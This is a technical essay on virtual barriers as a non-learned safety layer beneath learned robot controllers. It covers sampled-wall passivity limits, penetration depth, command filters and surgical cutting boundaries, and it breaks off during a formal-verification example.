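# Virtual barriers as a non-learned safety layer for learned robot controllers

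## What a virtual barrier is, and where it sits in a learned robot

A virtual barrier is a boundary that exists only in a robot's control software. An engineer marks off a region that the robot must not enter, and when the arm reaches the edge, the software resists or blocks the motion, much as a wall would. Engineers developed the technique before today's learned robots, for machines that a person steers by hand, such as surgical robots and remotely operated arms. Researchers also call it a virtual fixture, an active constraint or a haptic boundary ("haptic" refers to touch and felt force).

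Many newer robots instead take their commands from a learned policy, a neural network trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) to turn observations into commands. The largest such policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot motions. A learned policy can command a motion that nobody foresaw. A virtual barrier is ordinary code that an engineer can read and analyse, so it is a natural candidate for a safety layer between the network and the motors.

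### From camera image to motor torque

A learned robot runs at several speeds at once. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, describe one complete control stack, on a Franka Research 3 arm. Their policy issues a command 15 times a second: a small displacement and rotation of the gripper from its present pose. A trajectory generator turns the command into a smooth path with points one millisecond apart. A low-level controller, running a thousand times a second, then compares the path with the arm's measured motion and computes a corrected acceleration:

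$$a = a_{des} - k_p(x - x_{des}) - k_v(v - v_{des})$$

Here x and v are the measured position and velocity, the subscript "des" marks the planned values, and k_p and k_v are stiffness and damping gains that engineers tune by hand. The controller multiplies this acceleration by the arm's effective inertia to get a force, then converts the force into a torque for each joint motor. One cycle of this loop is called a servo tick and typically takes about a millisecond.

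The equation is an example of impedance control, which makes the robot behave like a spring and damper attached to a target position. If something pushes the arm aside, the arm pushes back, harder the further it is moved. When the target is inside an obstacle, the arm presses on the obstacle in proportion to the remaining distance, so setting the target effectively commands a force. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) see an advantage in policies that output such targets rather than raw torques, because the underlying controller keeps more of its stability margin.

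Large VLAs are too slow to run a new pass through the network for each target. *π0* (2024), which introduced a widely used VLA, reports that one pass takes 73 ms on a desktop graphics card, or 86 ms when the network runs off the robot over Wi-Fi. A controller that expects 50 targets a second needs one every 20 ms. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) makes the same comparison, using 76 ms for π0, and concludes that running the network at every step is practically unattainable.

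The usual remedy is action chunking, in which the network predicts a batch of future targets from one observation and the robot executes one batch while the next is being prepared. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a chunk lasts 0.5 to 2 seconds. New camera images don't affect the part of the chunk that the robot executes, and an arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers 25 cm in half a second. If something disturbs the arm in that time, only the servo loop responds, and it holds the commanded positions "whether or not that is appropriate". The target can also jump between chunks, because each new chunk starts from a stale observation and may not agree with the one still running.

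A virtual barrier belongs at the fast end of this stack. It reads the arm's position and velocity at every servo tick, without waiting for the network. But it doesn't perceive the scene, so it needs the forbidden region specified in the robot's coordinates. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, point out that when a vision system supplies that geometry, the camera's resolution, calibration and tracking limit the barrier's accuracy, and that changing light or an object blocking the view can disrupt the tracking.

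### Why the network comes without a bound

Training makes a network's average error small on a set of recorded examples. For instance, *FACTR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) minimises the mean squared difference between the joint positions its network predicts and those a human demonstrator chose. A low average error is evidence of how the network will perform on inputs that resemble the recordings, but not on an image unlike any of them.

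Robots can meet such inputs when the lighting or the objects differ from those in training, a problem known as distribution shift. A small error can also move the arm off the demonstrated path, where the next prediction is worse and can move it further off. *Imagine-RL* (2026) lists both among the failures that strong imitation training does not eliminate. Zhang and colleagues add that recordings of failures and near misses in contact are scarce, so there is the least data for the situations where a bound would matter most.

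Clipping each command to a fixed range limits that command, but not where a sequence of commands can take the robot. A hundred permitted steps of 5 mm in the same direction add up to half a metre.

Testing cannot provide a guarantee either. In the experiments of Parés-Morlans and colleagues, the VLA π0.5 wiped a whiteboard successfully in all 40 trials. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 7%, and only for boards and starting positions like those in the trials. A guarantee is proved from stated assumptions about the robot's model, sensing, timing and motor limits. If those assumptions do not restrict the policy's commands, the guarantee covers every command the network could issue. It no longer holds if any assumption is false, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the proof.

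### A ruler for the operator's hand

Virtual barriers began as an aid for human operators. In *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, a report for the US Air Force, Rosenberg (1992) defined virtual fixtures as abstract sensory information laid over an operator's perception of a remote site. He compared them to a ruler, which guides a pencil along a line and protects the workpiece when a knife slips. He imagined a surgeon operating through a robot, with a glass-like plane inside the patient's body that would stop the scalpel from going deeper.

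Rosenberg had eight people wear an upper-body exoskeleton and steer a remote robot arm to put pegs into holes, with and without surfaces that their hands could feel. The most effective fixture combined planes that funnelled the hand towards the hole with a tone that rose as the peg came close. It cut movement times by about half and raised a standard measure of operator performance by 70%.

The simplest fixture is more instructive for learned robots. It was a single plane that the operator could feel, and it kept their hand at the right height. Software already confined the robot's arm to that plane "regardless of the operator's commands", so the fixture did not change where the robot could go. People still worked 19% faster with it. The fixture became the famous idea, but a robot without an operator has more use for the software limit.

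### What changes when a network replaces the person

A person who runs into a felt wall notices it and yields. People also make good use of such forces in general: when Liu and colleagues relayed the contact forces on a robot arm back to the operator's hand, task completion rose by 64.7% and completion time fell by 37.4%. (Their apparatus also compensated for the weight of the control arm, so touch does not account for the whole gain.)

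A network yields to a push only if its inputs contain some sign of the push and it has been trained to back off in response. Often neither condition holds. π0 takes camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions as inputs, but not force, and *TaF-VLA* (2026) calls standard VLA policies effectively "force-blind".

Adding a force sensor does not settle the matter. Contact forces stay near zero for most of a demonstration, and Liu and colleagues found that networks given both force and images tend to disregard the force. They had to blur the images early in training before the network made proper use of it. Parés-Morlans and colleagues ran a more direct check. They retrained three force-equipped VLAs with random noise in place of the sensor readings and compared the success rates:

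| Model | Key insertion, real force | Key insertion, noise | Button push, real force | Button push, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-VLA | 15% | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| ForceVLA | 42.5% | 15% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| FACT (their own design) | 60% | 5% | 75% | 17.5% |

For TA-VLA, neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no sign that the force readings helped it. ForceVLA gained from them on one task. FACT depended on them heavily, which shows that a network can learn to use force if its designers build and train it to do so. In a characteristic failure on the key task, the key reached the hard stop at the end of the lock and the policy kept pushing. The experiment measured whether policies finished tasks, not whether they retreated from a wall, so it is only indirect evidence about barriers, but it gives little reason to expect a policy to yield by default.

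A virtual wall is also harder to sense than a real one because the arm's own motors produce its force. A sensor mounted between the wrist and the gripper registers hardly any of that force, apart from the gripper's inertia as the arm slows down, and a measurement of external joint torque excludes the motors' contribution by definition. The policy's inputs can still show that the arm is not where the last command should have put it, but demonstrations recorded without invisible walls contain few examples of how to respond.

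If the policy outputs displacements from the present pose, as in the Franka stack above, an arm blocked by the barrier receives a similar push at every policy step. If the policy outputs absolute positions, the target may move past the barrier, and the impedance controller's spring then pulls harder as the gap between the arm and the target widens.

### Adding a force, or having the last word

Because the network may never yield, everything depends on how the barrier and the policy's command combine. A resisting layer adds an opposing force to the command, which still reaches the motors. A command filter replaces or alters the command before it reaches them. With F for force along one axis, the two designs are:

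$$\text{resisting layer:}\quad F_{motor} = F_{policy} + F_{barrier}(x, v)$$

$$\text{command filter:}\quad F_{motor} = \varphi(F_{policy}, x, v)$$

where φ is a rule that passes harmless commands through unchanged. A sum is itself one way of altering a number, so the formulas alone do not separate the designs. What separates them is the effect of a stronger command. Under a resisting layer, a policy that pushes harder gets further. A command filter picks its output so that the limit holds whatever the policy asked for.

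Both designs already existed for human operators. Abbott and colleagues describe a resisting layer in which the wall acts as a spring and damper. The tool must enter the forbidden region a little before the wall produces any force, and the distance the robot travels past the barrier before it stops is called the penetration depth. They also describe a command filter for robots that accept velocity commands, in which the software never commands motion into the region. Newer filters follow the same principle with more elaborate rules. Zhang and colleagues describe several that change a learned command as little as safety permits. Among them are control barrier functions, which limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of its safe set (the states that the layer guarantees the robot will not leave).

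A surgeon can benefit from being able to push through a barrier. The software may have put the boundary in the wrong place, and Abbott and colleagues wanted the user to keep ultimate control. This argument is much weaker when a network replaces the surgeon, since there is no particular reason to trust the policy over the barrier in a situation that is new to both. But a misplaced boundary is still a problem, because the filter will block a correct motion just as firmly as a dangerous one.

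A virtual barrier can have final control over a robot's commands without fully controlling its motion, because an arm that is already moving has to brake, and its joints may flex while it does. Abbott and colleagues ran tests with eight users on a one-axis device that had a spring between its tool and its drive. To keep the tool out of the forbidden region, they had to shift the barrier to allow for the robot's momentum and the give of the user's hand.

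A barrier that pushes can also add energy to the system. A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. A steel spring is passive, but a simulated one may not be, because the controller updates its force only once per servo tick, and this limits how stiff the wall can be. Passivity matters because connected passive parts cannot drive each other into growing oscillation. Abbott and colleagues treat a passive barrier and a passive human as enough for a stable system. A learned policy is not guaranteed to be passive, since it can draw on the motors' power supply for as long as it runs. Passivity also does not limit penetration depth, so the arm will go a long way into a very soft spring even though the spring is passive.

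### One arm, in numbers

To compare safety layers on equal terms, take a single arm that moves along one axis towards a forbidden region.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Effective mass | 4 kg |
| Speed of approach | 0.5 m/s |
| Kinetic energy | 0.5 J |
| Largest force the policy can command | 40 N |
| Largest total force from the motors | 80 N |
| Servo tick | 1 ms |
| Policy tick | 20 ms |

The effective mass is the arm's inertia at its tool along this axis, so the kinetic energy is ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 J. Ordinary code outside the network limits the force to 40 N, and in the worst case the policy pushes towards the region with all of it. Some policies output a force directly, including the one trained by reinforcement learning in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025). For a policy that outputs positions, the 40 N represents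 the impedance controller's pull towards its target. The policy tick is the interval at which new commands reach the controller. With action chunking, a command may be based on an observation that is many ticks old.

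## The simulated spring wall: how hard it can push back

The simplest barrier for this arm is a spring and damper that the controller switches on at the boundary. If x is the depth past the boundary and v the inward speed, the wall adds this force to the policy's command:

$$F_{barrier} = \begin{cases} -(Kx + Bv) & x > 0 \\ 0 & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

K is the wall's stiffness in newtons per metre, and B is its virtual damping in newton-seconds per metre. At every servo tick, the controller reads the arm's position, computes the force, and holds it until the next tick. The formula doesn't limit K, so in principle an engineer could make the wall as stiff as steel. In practice, the wall's stiffness is limited because a spring that updates only once per tick adds energy to the arm, and because the motors have a maximum force.

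### How a sampled spring leaks energy

Suppose the arm moves into the wall at a steady speed v. At the start of a tick, it is at depth x and the controller sets the force to Kx. By the end of the tick, T seconds later, the arm is vT deeper. A steel spring's force would have risen steadily to K(x + vT), but the simulated spring's force stays at Kx. The simulated spring therefore takes ½K(vT)² less energy out of the arm, which is the area of the triangle between the two forces plotted against depth.

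On the way out, the held force was computed for a deeper position than the arm's current one, so the wall pushes too hard and gives the arm an extra ½K(vT)² of energy per tick. This adds to the energy the wall did not absorb on the way in.

Friction in the mechanism can absorb the difference. If the joints have a viscous damping b, the drag is bv, and over one tick it removes bv²T of energy. Weir and Colgate, in *Stability of Haptic Displays*, set the leak against this loss:

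$$\tfrac{1}{2}K(vT)^2 \le b v^2 T \quad\Rightarrow\quad K \le \frac{2b}{T}$$

The speed cancels, so the limit on stiffness is the same for a gentle touch and a hard impact.

Delay also explains the limit, because the held force is on average half a tick old. A spring that acts on positions τ seconds old pushes with roughly K(x − vτ). This is a normal spring plus a damper of size Kτ with the wrong sign, which adds energy to the motion instead of removing it. Half a tick of delay gives a negative damping of KT/2, so the real damping must be larger than that.

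Colgate and Schenkel derived the exact condition in 1997, for a wall that also has virtual damping and estimates velocity from successive position readings:

$$b > \frac{KT}{2} + |B|$$

A one-axis device is passive if and only if it meets this condition. Because of the second term, virtual damping requires additional real damping instead of offsetting the leak. For the example arm, the textbook damping that stops a 4 kg mass from bouncing on a 2,000 N/m spring is 2√(Km), or 179 N·s/m. If the software supplies all of that, passivity requires 180 N·s/m of real damping in the joints, which would prevent the bouncing without any virtual damping. The joints would also resist the arm's motion with 90 N at 0.5 m/s, which is more than the motors can overcome.

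Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024) found in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound for a Class of Sampled-Data Systems* that one step of the 1997 derivation was not properly justified. They supplied a full proof, which confirmed the condition. Their model still leaves out amplifier and sensor dynamics, nonlinearity and noise.

When a wall breaks the condition by a wide margin, the arm usually chatters. It crosses the boundary between two readings, the next reading shows it well inside the wall, and a large force throws it back out. The force is zero outside the wall, so the cycle repeats only if something drives the arm back in. A policy that keeps pushing will do that for as long as it runs.

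A wall that fails the passivity condition won't necessarily chatter. Passivity guarantees stability with every passive partner, including ones no robot will meet, and Weir and Colgate call it a sometimes restrictive way to keep a wall stable. Engineers who model the stiffness of a real human arm can show that much stiffer walls remain stable. Nobody has an equivalent model of a large neural network, so going past the passive limit is harder to justify with a learned policy.

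### When the thing pushing is not passive

The condition also assumes that whatever holds the tool is itself passive, which a learned policy need not be. Roberts and colleagues extended the result to operators that fall short of passivity. If a linear operator behaves at worst like a negative damper of size η, the required damping rises by exactly that amount:

$$b > \frac{KT}{2} + |B| + \eta$$

To see roughly how large η could be, suppose a policy pulls the arm towards a target like a 400 N/m spring and acts on observations that are 50 ms old. By the same reasoning as for the sampled wall, it adds negative damping of 400 × 0.05 = 20 N·s/m. The 2,000 N/m wall needs only 1 N·s/m of damping at a 1 ms tick, a twentieth as much. The 20 is only an illustration, because a real network isn't linear and the theorem doesn't cover it. Still, I expect a slow policy to add more unwanted energy than a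 fast wall.

### What the encoders add

Position sensors report in steps. An arm can move by one step, Δ, before the reading changes, and a spring that misses a movement of Δ leaks up to ½KΔ². Dry friction in the joints, a constant force f_c, removes f_cΔ over the same distance, which gives a second limit on stiffness. Abbott and Okamura (2005), in *Effects of position quantization and sampling rate on virtual-wall passivity*, combined the two for a wall without virtual damping:

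$$K \le \min\left(\frac{2b}{T},\ \frac{2f_c}{\Delta}\right)$$

One of the two terms usually dominates. Weir and Colgate report that in their experiment, the limit from damping and tick length was almost two orders of magnitude lower than the limit from dry friction and encoder resolution. The example arm would probably be similar. If its encoders resolve 0.1 mm at the tool, a 2,000 N/m wall needs only 0.1 N of dry friction.

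Encoder steps do more harm through the velocity estimate. The simplest estimate divides the change in position by the tick length, so a single 0.1 mm step in a 1 ms tick registers as 0.1 m/s, even if the arm is barely moving. Virtual damping of 179 N·s/m turns that into an 18 N force spike. Averaging over ten ticks cuts the spike to a tenth, but the estimate is then about 5 ms old, and delay is what made the wall leak. Weir and Colgate describe a compromise that uses a long averaging window when the arm moves slowly and a short one when it moves fast.

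### How deep the arm goes

Even a perfect spring has to give way before it can stop anything. Leave out damping and the sampling leak, and let the policy push with its full 40 N throughout. The arm stops when the spring has absorbed both its kinetic energy and the work the policy has done on the way in:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}Kx^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + Fx$$

With K = 2,000 N/m this becomes 1,000x² = 0.5 + 40x, so x = 0.05 m and the arm goes 50 mm into the forbidden region. If the policy had stopped pushing at the boundary, the arm would have gone 22 mm in.

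The arm then bounces until friction damps the motion. It comes to rest F/K = 20 mm inside the region, where the spring force balances the force commanded by the policy, and stays there until the policy changes its command.

In theory, a stiffer wall reduces penetration. Limiting it to 5 mm takes a stiffness of 56,000 N/m, which produces a spring force of 280 N at that depth. The policy's 40 N cancels part of that force, so the motors would have to deliver the remaining 240 N, three times what they can.

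The motor limit sets a minimum penetration depth for any choice of K and B. Even if the motors push outward with their maximum 80 N from the instant the arm crosses the boundary, removing 0.5 J takes 0.5/80 m, or 6.25 mm. A spring lets the arm go deeper because its force starts at zero and stays below 80 N for the first few millimetres.

| Wall stiffness | Depth, unlimited motors | Depth, 80 N motors | Real damping needed, 1 ms tick | Real damping needed, 20 ms tick |
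|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 N/m | 50 mm | 50 mm | 1 N·s/m | 20 N·s/m |
| 4,800 N/m | 25 mm | 25 mm | 2.4 N·s/m | 48 N·s/m |
| 56,000 N/m | 5 mm | 7.9 mm | 28 N·s/m | 560 N·s/m |

The middle row shows the stiffest wall whose force the motors can produce all the way to the stopping point. A stiffer wall only reaches the full 80 N slightly sooner, while the required damping keeps growing in proportion to the stiffness.

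These figures assume that the software applies the 80 N limit to the sum of the two commands, a detail that is easy to overlook in the code. If it instead clips the barrier's force to 80 N and then adds the policy's 40 N, only 40 N is left to slow the arm, and the best possible stopping distance doubles to 12.5 mm.

The floor also rises with the square of the speed, to 25 mm at 1 m/s. If the forbidden region contains something the arm must not touch, the wall has to start outside the region. Marayong, Na and Okamura proposed such a fixture in 2007, with a boundary that moves according to the user's speed or force.

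### Where in the stack the barrier must run

The last two columns of the table already give a reason to run the wall in the servo loop rather than the policy's loop. When the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the 2,000 N/m wall leaks 0.1 J in a single 20 ms tick, which is a fifth of the arm's kinetic energy. In a 1 ms tick it leaks 0.25 mJ.

A slow barrier also reacts late. In the worst case, the arm crosses the boundary just after a reading, and the policy accelerates it for a whole tick before the wall exerts any force. With a 1 ms tick, this delay hardly matters, and motors that then brake at full force stop the arm about 7 mm past the boundary. With a 20 ms tick, the arm is already 12 mm past the boundary and moving at 0.7 m/s when braking starts, and it stops at about 24 mm.

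A fast loop is not enough if its data are old. Roberts and colleagues worked out the effect of delay, and for a pure spring that acts on readings n ticks old the requirement becomes

$$b > (2n+1)\frac{KT}{2}$$

A delay of one tick triples the damping needed. For the 2,000 N/m wall, a barrier that runs every millisecond on positions 20 ms old needs 41 N·s/m of damping, about twice as much as one that runs every 20 ms on current positions. The barrier therefore has to run in the servo loop and take the arm's position from the joint encoders rather than from a camera.

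### Nine fixtures and six users

Researchers have mostly tested such walls with people in control. In *Virtual Fixture Architectures for Telemanipulation*, Abbott and Okamura (2003) asked whether the barrier should act on the device that gives the commands or on the arm that carries them out. This question also matters for a robot without an operator.

They built a teleoperation system with one degree of freedom from two motorised paddles. The user moved the master paddle, and the slave paddle followed it and pressed on a soft sponge. The master had either no fixture, a soft spring wall or a hard one. The slave had either no fixture, a soft spring wall or what they called an infinite fixture, in which the software didn't pass on commanded motion beyond the boundary. This gave nine combinations, including one with no fixture on either paddle.

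Each combination was tested on four control architectures. In the simplest, the slave tracked the master's position and the user felt nothing. In the second, each device tracked the other. The other two added measured contact force to these schemes. Six users touched the sponge without pressing it, or pressed it to a depth of 4 mm, where the boundary lay. With three repetitions, this came to 1,296 runs.

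Abbott and Okamura scored how closely the slave's position matched the master's (tracking), how well the fixture kept the slave out of the forbidden region (safety), and how well it let the user work right up to the region's edge (submittance).

- On tracking, one combination was worse than the rest under all four architectures: an infinite fixture on the slave with nothing on the master. The user's hand carried on while the slave stood still.
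- On safety, a soft spring wall on the slave needed a fixture on the master as well, under three of the four architectures. Without one, the user could drag the slave some distance through the spring before it produced enough force to stop.
- On submittance, the combinations with an infinite slave fixture ranked last under every architecture. The sponge pushed the slave back from its commanded position, and since the command could not go past the boundary, the slave stopped short of it.

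No combination won on all three, and Abbott and Okamura concluded that the choice depends on the application.

With a learned policy, there is no hand on a master device to push against, so only the slave-side fixtures remain. Users dragged the slave through the soft spring. The infinite fixture is a command filter, and its main fault was a mismatch between hand and tool, which a network does not feel. The experiment therefore favours filtering the command, but only weakly, because the users knew where the boundary was and were trying to respect it, and a policy may do neither.

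However, Abbott and colleagues later added that a slave-side spring wall was the most effective at resisting disturbances that act on the slave itself, such as a knock. A filter on the command can seem infinitely stiff to whoever gives the commands, but if the arm yields when pushed, an outside force can still move it across the boundary.

### Cancelling the inward velocity

If a spring wastes its first few millimetres, an obvious repair is to brake hard at once. Hennekens, Constantinescu and Steinbuch, in *Continuous Impulsive Force Controller for Forbidden-Region Virtual Fixtures*, computed the force that would bring the inward velocity to zero within one tick. Along a single axis it is

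$$F = -\frac{mv}{T}$$

An earlier method applied this impulse once, on entry. The newer version recomputes it at every tick while the user pushes into the region. It also adds the impulse to an ordinary spring and damper, because cancelling velocity alone doesn't stop the arm from drifting. The tests ran all three controllers on a planar haptic device with a simulated 2 kg object, a 15,000 N/m wall and a force loop running at 512 Hz.

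| Impact speed | Depth: spring and damper | Depth: single impulse | Depth: repeated impulse | Time inside: spring and damper | Time inside: repeated impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm/s | 0.45 mm | 0.15 mm | 0.12 mm | 0.04 s | 0.20 s |
| 100 mm/s | 0.82 mm | 0.34 mm | 0.24 mm | 0.04 s | 0.27 s |
| 150 mm/s | 1.31 mm | 0.49 mm | 0.42 mm | 0.04 s | 0.29 s |

Most of the improvement in penetration depth comes from the first impulse. The repeated impulses remove the bounce by resisting outward motion as well, which keeps the object inside the region several times longer. People may prefer a wall that doesn't bounce, but a robot's safety layer has less reason to slow the arm on its way out.

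The gain does not carry over to the arm in the running example. Hennekens and colleagues needed about 154 N at their highest speed. Stopping the arm's 4 kg at 0.5 m/s within a millisecond takes 2,000 N, twenty-five times the motors' limit. At that limit of 80 N, the same correction takes 25 ticks, during which the arm travels the same 6.25 mm as before. Their users also let go of the device just before impact, so the experiment did not include a persistent push. If the policy pushed with a steady 40 N, the impulses alone would let the arm creep inward at 10 mm/s, because the push adds a little speed in every tick before the next correction.

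The method also relies on a correct value for the mass. If that value is more than twice the true mass, each correction overshoots by more than the speed it was meant to remove, and the oscillation grows. Hennekens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the controller stable.

### A wall that gives way and stays put

Even a perfectly passive spring wall stores energy. When the arm is 50 mm deep in the 2,000 N/m wall, the spring holds 2.5 J, five times the energy the arm arrived with. The policy supplied the other 2 J by pushing into the wall. If the policy stops pushing at that moment, with its next batch of commands, the wall throws the arm out at 1.1 m/s, more than twice its approach speed.

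*A Control Framework to Generate Nonenergy-Storing Virtual Fixtures* (Kikuuwe, Takesue and Fujimoto, 2008) addresses the same concern about a surgeon relaxing their grip. It replaces the spring with simulated plasticity, which behaves like dry friction. If the surgeon pushes with less than a chosen yield force R, the tool does not move into the region. Above R, the tool slides inward against a constant resistance of R, and it stays where it is when the push ends.

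Programming this friction directly makes the device buzz, because the friction force flips direction whenever the measured velocity crosses zero. Kikuuwe and colleagues put an imaginary massless point, called a proxy, between the tool and the friction. A stiff spring and damper tie the tool to the proxy, which moves only when their combined force reaches the yield force R. The spring, whose stiffness is K, can store at most R²/2K of energy, which is 4.5 mJ for the 3 N yield force and 1,000 N/m stiffness used on their first device.

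On their second device, a heavier arm with a 20 N yield force, the simulated object slid a few millimetres past the boundary after an impact. This happened for the same reason that the impulsive controller fails. Stopping a mass M within one tick takes a force of Mv/T, which can be larger than R. They fixed this by holding the proxy on the boundary for a few ticks after contact. The fix works for a simulated mass, which software can stop directly, but not for the 4 kg of a real arm.

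With plasticity, the fixture also applies no force to bring the tool back after a penetration, as Bischof, Glück and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Path/Surface Following Control Approach to Generate Virtual Fixtures*. Bowyer and Rodriguez y Baena later redirected the friction so that it helps the operator leave the region, but their fixture still only dissipates energy, so it cannot move a stationary arm.

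A surgeon who pushes harder than the yield force R has presumably noticed the wall and decided to go through it. A network's force doesn't indicate such a decision, since it may be large only because the target lies far beyond the boundary.

The yield force then has to be higher than the largest force the policy can command. On the running arm, a yield force of 40 N or less never stops the arm while the policy pushes with its full 40 N. At 80 N the arm stops after 12.5 mm, and at 120 N, where the motors reach their limit, it stops after 6.25 mm. Both distances are shorter than the spring wall's 50 mm because the resistance is at full strength from the start. The arm also doesn't rebound.

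They depend on the ordinary code that caps the policy at 40 N, so that code becomes part of the barrier. They also assume that nothing else pushes on the arm. If a person leans on the arm with 50 N while the policy adds its 40 N, an 80 N wall yields, and the arm stays at the new depth after the person has gone. If an engineer wants a way through a misplaced boundary, it is better to give a person a switch than to let the policy push through the wall.

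## Surgical cutting boundaries and a machine-checked proof

Surgeons have used virtual barriers on patients since the early 2000s, mostly in knee replacements, where they saw or mill the ends of the bones so that an implant fits. The barrier confines the cutting tool to the bone they plan to remove, so a misplaced barrier puts the cut in the wrong place.

### From a scan to a wall

Imperial College London built one of the first such systems, a small arm called Acrobot (for "active constraint robot"). The surgeon holds the cutter at the end of the arm and moves it by hand. *Active Constraints for Robotic Knee Surgery* (Davies, 2006) describes planning software that combines a CT scan of the leg with computer models of the implants. The surgeon uses the software to position the implant and plan the cuts, and the software generates the regions that will confine the cuts.

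These regions are in the scan's coordinates, and the robot needs them in its own. Engineers call the step that connects the two registration. In Imperial College London's *Acrobot*, the surgeon touches the exposed bone at many points, and the software fits this cloud of points to the scanned surface. The standard method looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

$$\sum_j \lVert R q_j + t - c_j \rVert^2$$

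where q_j is a touched point and c_j is the point on the scanned surface nearest to it after the shift. The nearest points change as the fit improves, so the software alternates between finding them and recalculating R and t.

Mako, a larger robotic arm now sold by Stryker, works in much the same way. Its maker bought Acrobot's technology in 2013. *Surgical Technique for Complementing Robotic-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty in Middle-Aged Patients* describes how the surgeon maps the knee with a handheld probe and the software matches the map to the CT scan. The surgeon also pins trackers to the thigh bone and shin bone so the boundary can move with the leg.

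Acrobot's arm moves freely where the plan removes bone and resists the surgeon's hand everywhere else. Mako also pushes back at the boundary. Souipas, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, contrast both systems with NAVIO, a handheld tool that can't push back because no robot arm holds it. NAVIO slows or stops its rotating cutter when the surgeon leaves the planned region, without restricting the hand's movement. A learned robot could use the same method with a drill or a blade, but it wouldn't help when the danger is the moving arm itself.

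A robot needs strong motors to push back against the surgeon, who has to be able to tell the virtual wall's resistance from the bone's. Souipas and colleagues cite measured forces of 14 to 23 N for grinding a pig's skull and 176 to 198 N for drilling a human thigh bone. The 80 N arm in the running example could push back hard enough for the grinding but not for the drilling.

### Thirteen knees against fifteen

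*Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement* (Cobb, Henckel and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomised trial of Acrobot in 27 patients (28 knees) awaiting replacement of one side of the joint. The main measure was the angle between the thigh bone and the shin bone, seen from the front on a CT scan. *Seven year follow up of a PRCT* (Henckel, Alsop and colleagues, 2012) reports later scores for the surviving patients whose implants were still in place.

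| Outcome | Acrobot | Conventional surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Knees operated on | 13 | 15 |
| Angle within 2° of the plan | 13 | 6 |
| Implants replaced within seven years | 1, after an injury | 3, because of pain |
| Patients scored at seven years | 11 | 11 |
| Mean Knee Society score (higher is better) | 183 | 138 |
| Mean WOMAC score (lower is better) | 27 | 44 |

The difference in alignment is too large to be due to chance. The operations took longer with the robot, but Cobb and colleagues saw no adverse effects. The seven-year scores were also better with Acrobot, even though they exclude the three conventional knees that failed. But with only eleven patients in each group, these scores are weak evidence of long-term benefit.

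The trial compared the barrier, planning software and registration as a package against conventional surgery, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the barrier. Thirteen successes out of thirteen are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 21%.

Later studies measured the cuts themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracies of bone resection, implant position, and limb alignment*, compared 36 Mako operations by one surgeon with their plans. *Accuracy of the Imageless Mode of the ROSA Robotic System* gives the mean errors as 0.4 to 0.7 mm. It also cites a series of 203 knees that experienced surgeons cut with hand tools and checked with callipers, where the errors averaged close to zero with a spread of about half a millimetre. Skilled surgeons can evidently match the robot by hand, so the barrier is more useful for preventing the occasional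 bad cut than for improving the typical one.

### When the wall is in the wrong place

The barrier enforces the boundary wherever registration places it. Kikkuri (2024), in *Accuracy of surgeon-derived versus CT-based bony landmark registration during robotic-assisted TKA*, analysed 84 patients whose bone surface had already been fitted to within 0.2 mm. The surgeon then located landmarks by touch and sight, including the two bony bumps that define an axis across the knee. That axis differed from the CT-based axis by up to 7.9° in one direction and 9.7° in the other.

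A rotation error of 9.7° puts a boundary 5 mm out of place 30 mm from the pivot. Systems that plan from a CT scan can take the landmarks from the scan, but systems without one, such as NAVIO, depend on the surgeon to locate them by touch. A check that doesn't depend on the registration can reveal this kind of error, which a good surface fit doesn't. The surgeons in *Kinematically aligned total knee arthroplasty via subvastus approach* still measure every Mako cut with callipers before making the next one.

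Bone keeps its shape, so once the software has registered a thigh bone, six numbers (three for position and three for rotation) describe where all of it is. Soft tissue moves and deforms while the surgeon works on it, as Imperial College London's *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery* points out, so the boundary has to change shape during the operation. The software then has to measure the tissue's surface continuously, often with a camera.

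Souipas and colleagues tested camera-based boundaries on a small robot that a person guides by hand. A neural network located objects in the colour image, and software built the boundary from its output. The robot kept the operator out of a forbidden region in every attempt, but the network located the object correctly only 54.7% of the time. For a learned robot in an unfamiliar room, finding the boundary may likewise be harder than enforcing it.

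### A claim about every possible motion

No trial can cover every motion of a surgeon's hand, so in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) set out to prove that a barrier holds for all of them. They analysed an experimental skull-base surgery robot that an earlier team had tested on a cadaver.

The surgeon describes the permitted volume with planes, each with a safe side. During the operation, the surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. The robot senses the force of the surgeon's hand and moves the tool at a velocity proportional to it. The tool moves freely in the middle of the volume, slows within a distance D of a plane, and should stop at the plane.

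Such a system is hard to reason about because the tool moves continuously while the code makes decisions only at intervals. The researchers used differential dynamic logic, which describes both in one short program. The program has assignments, choices and loops, like ordinary code. It also has a command that gives a variable any value whatsoever, and another that lets differential equations run for a while. One cycle of the robot looks like this:

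1. The surgeon's force starts to change at an arbitrary rate.
2. The control code calculates how much to slow the tool.
3. The tool moves according to its equations for any time up to ε, the longest possible wait before the next decision.

The cycle repeats any number of times. For a plane through the point r, with a unit vector n pointing to its safe side, a tool tip at p is safe if

$$(p - r)\cdot n \ge 0$$

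and the safety claim for the control program, ctrl, is

$$\text{safe} \rightarrow [\text{ctrl}]\ \text{safe}$$

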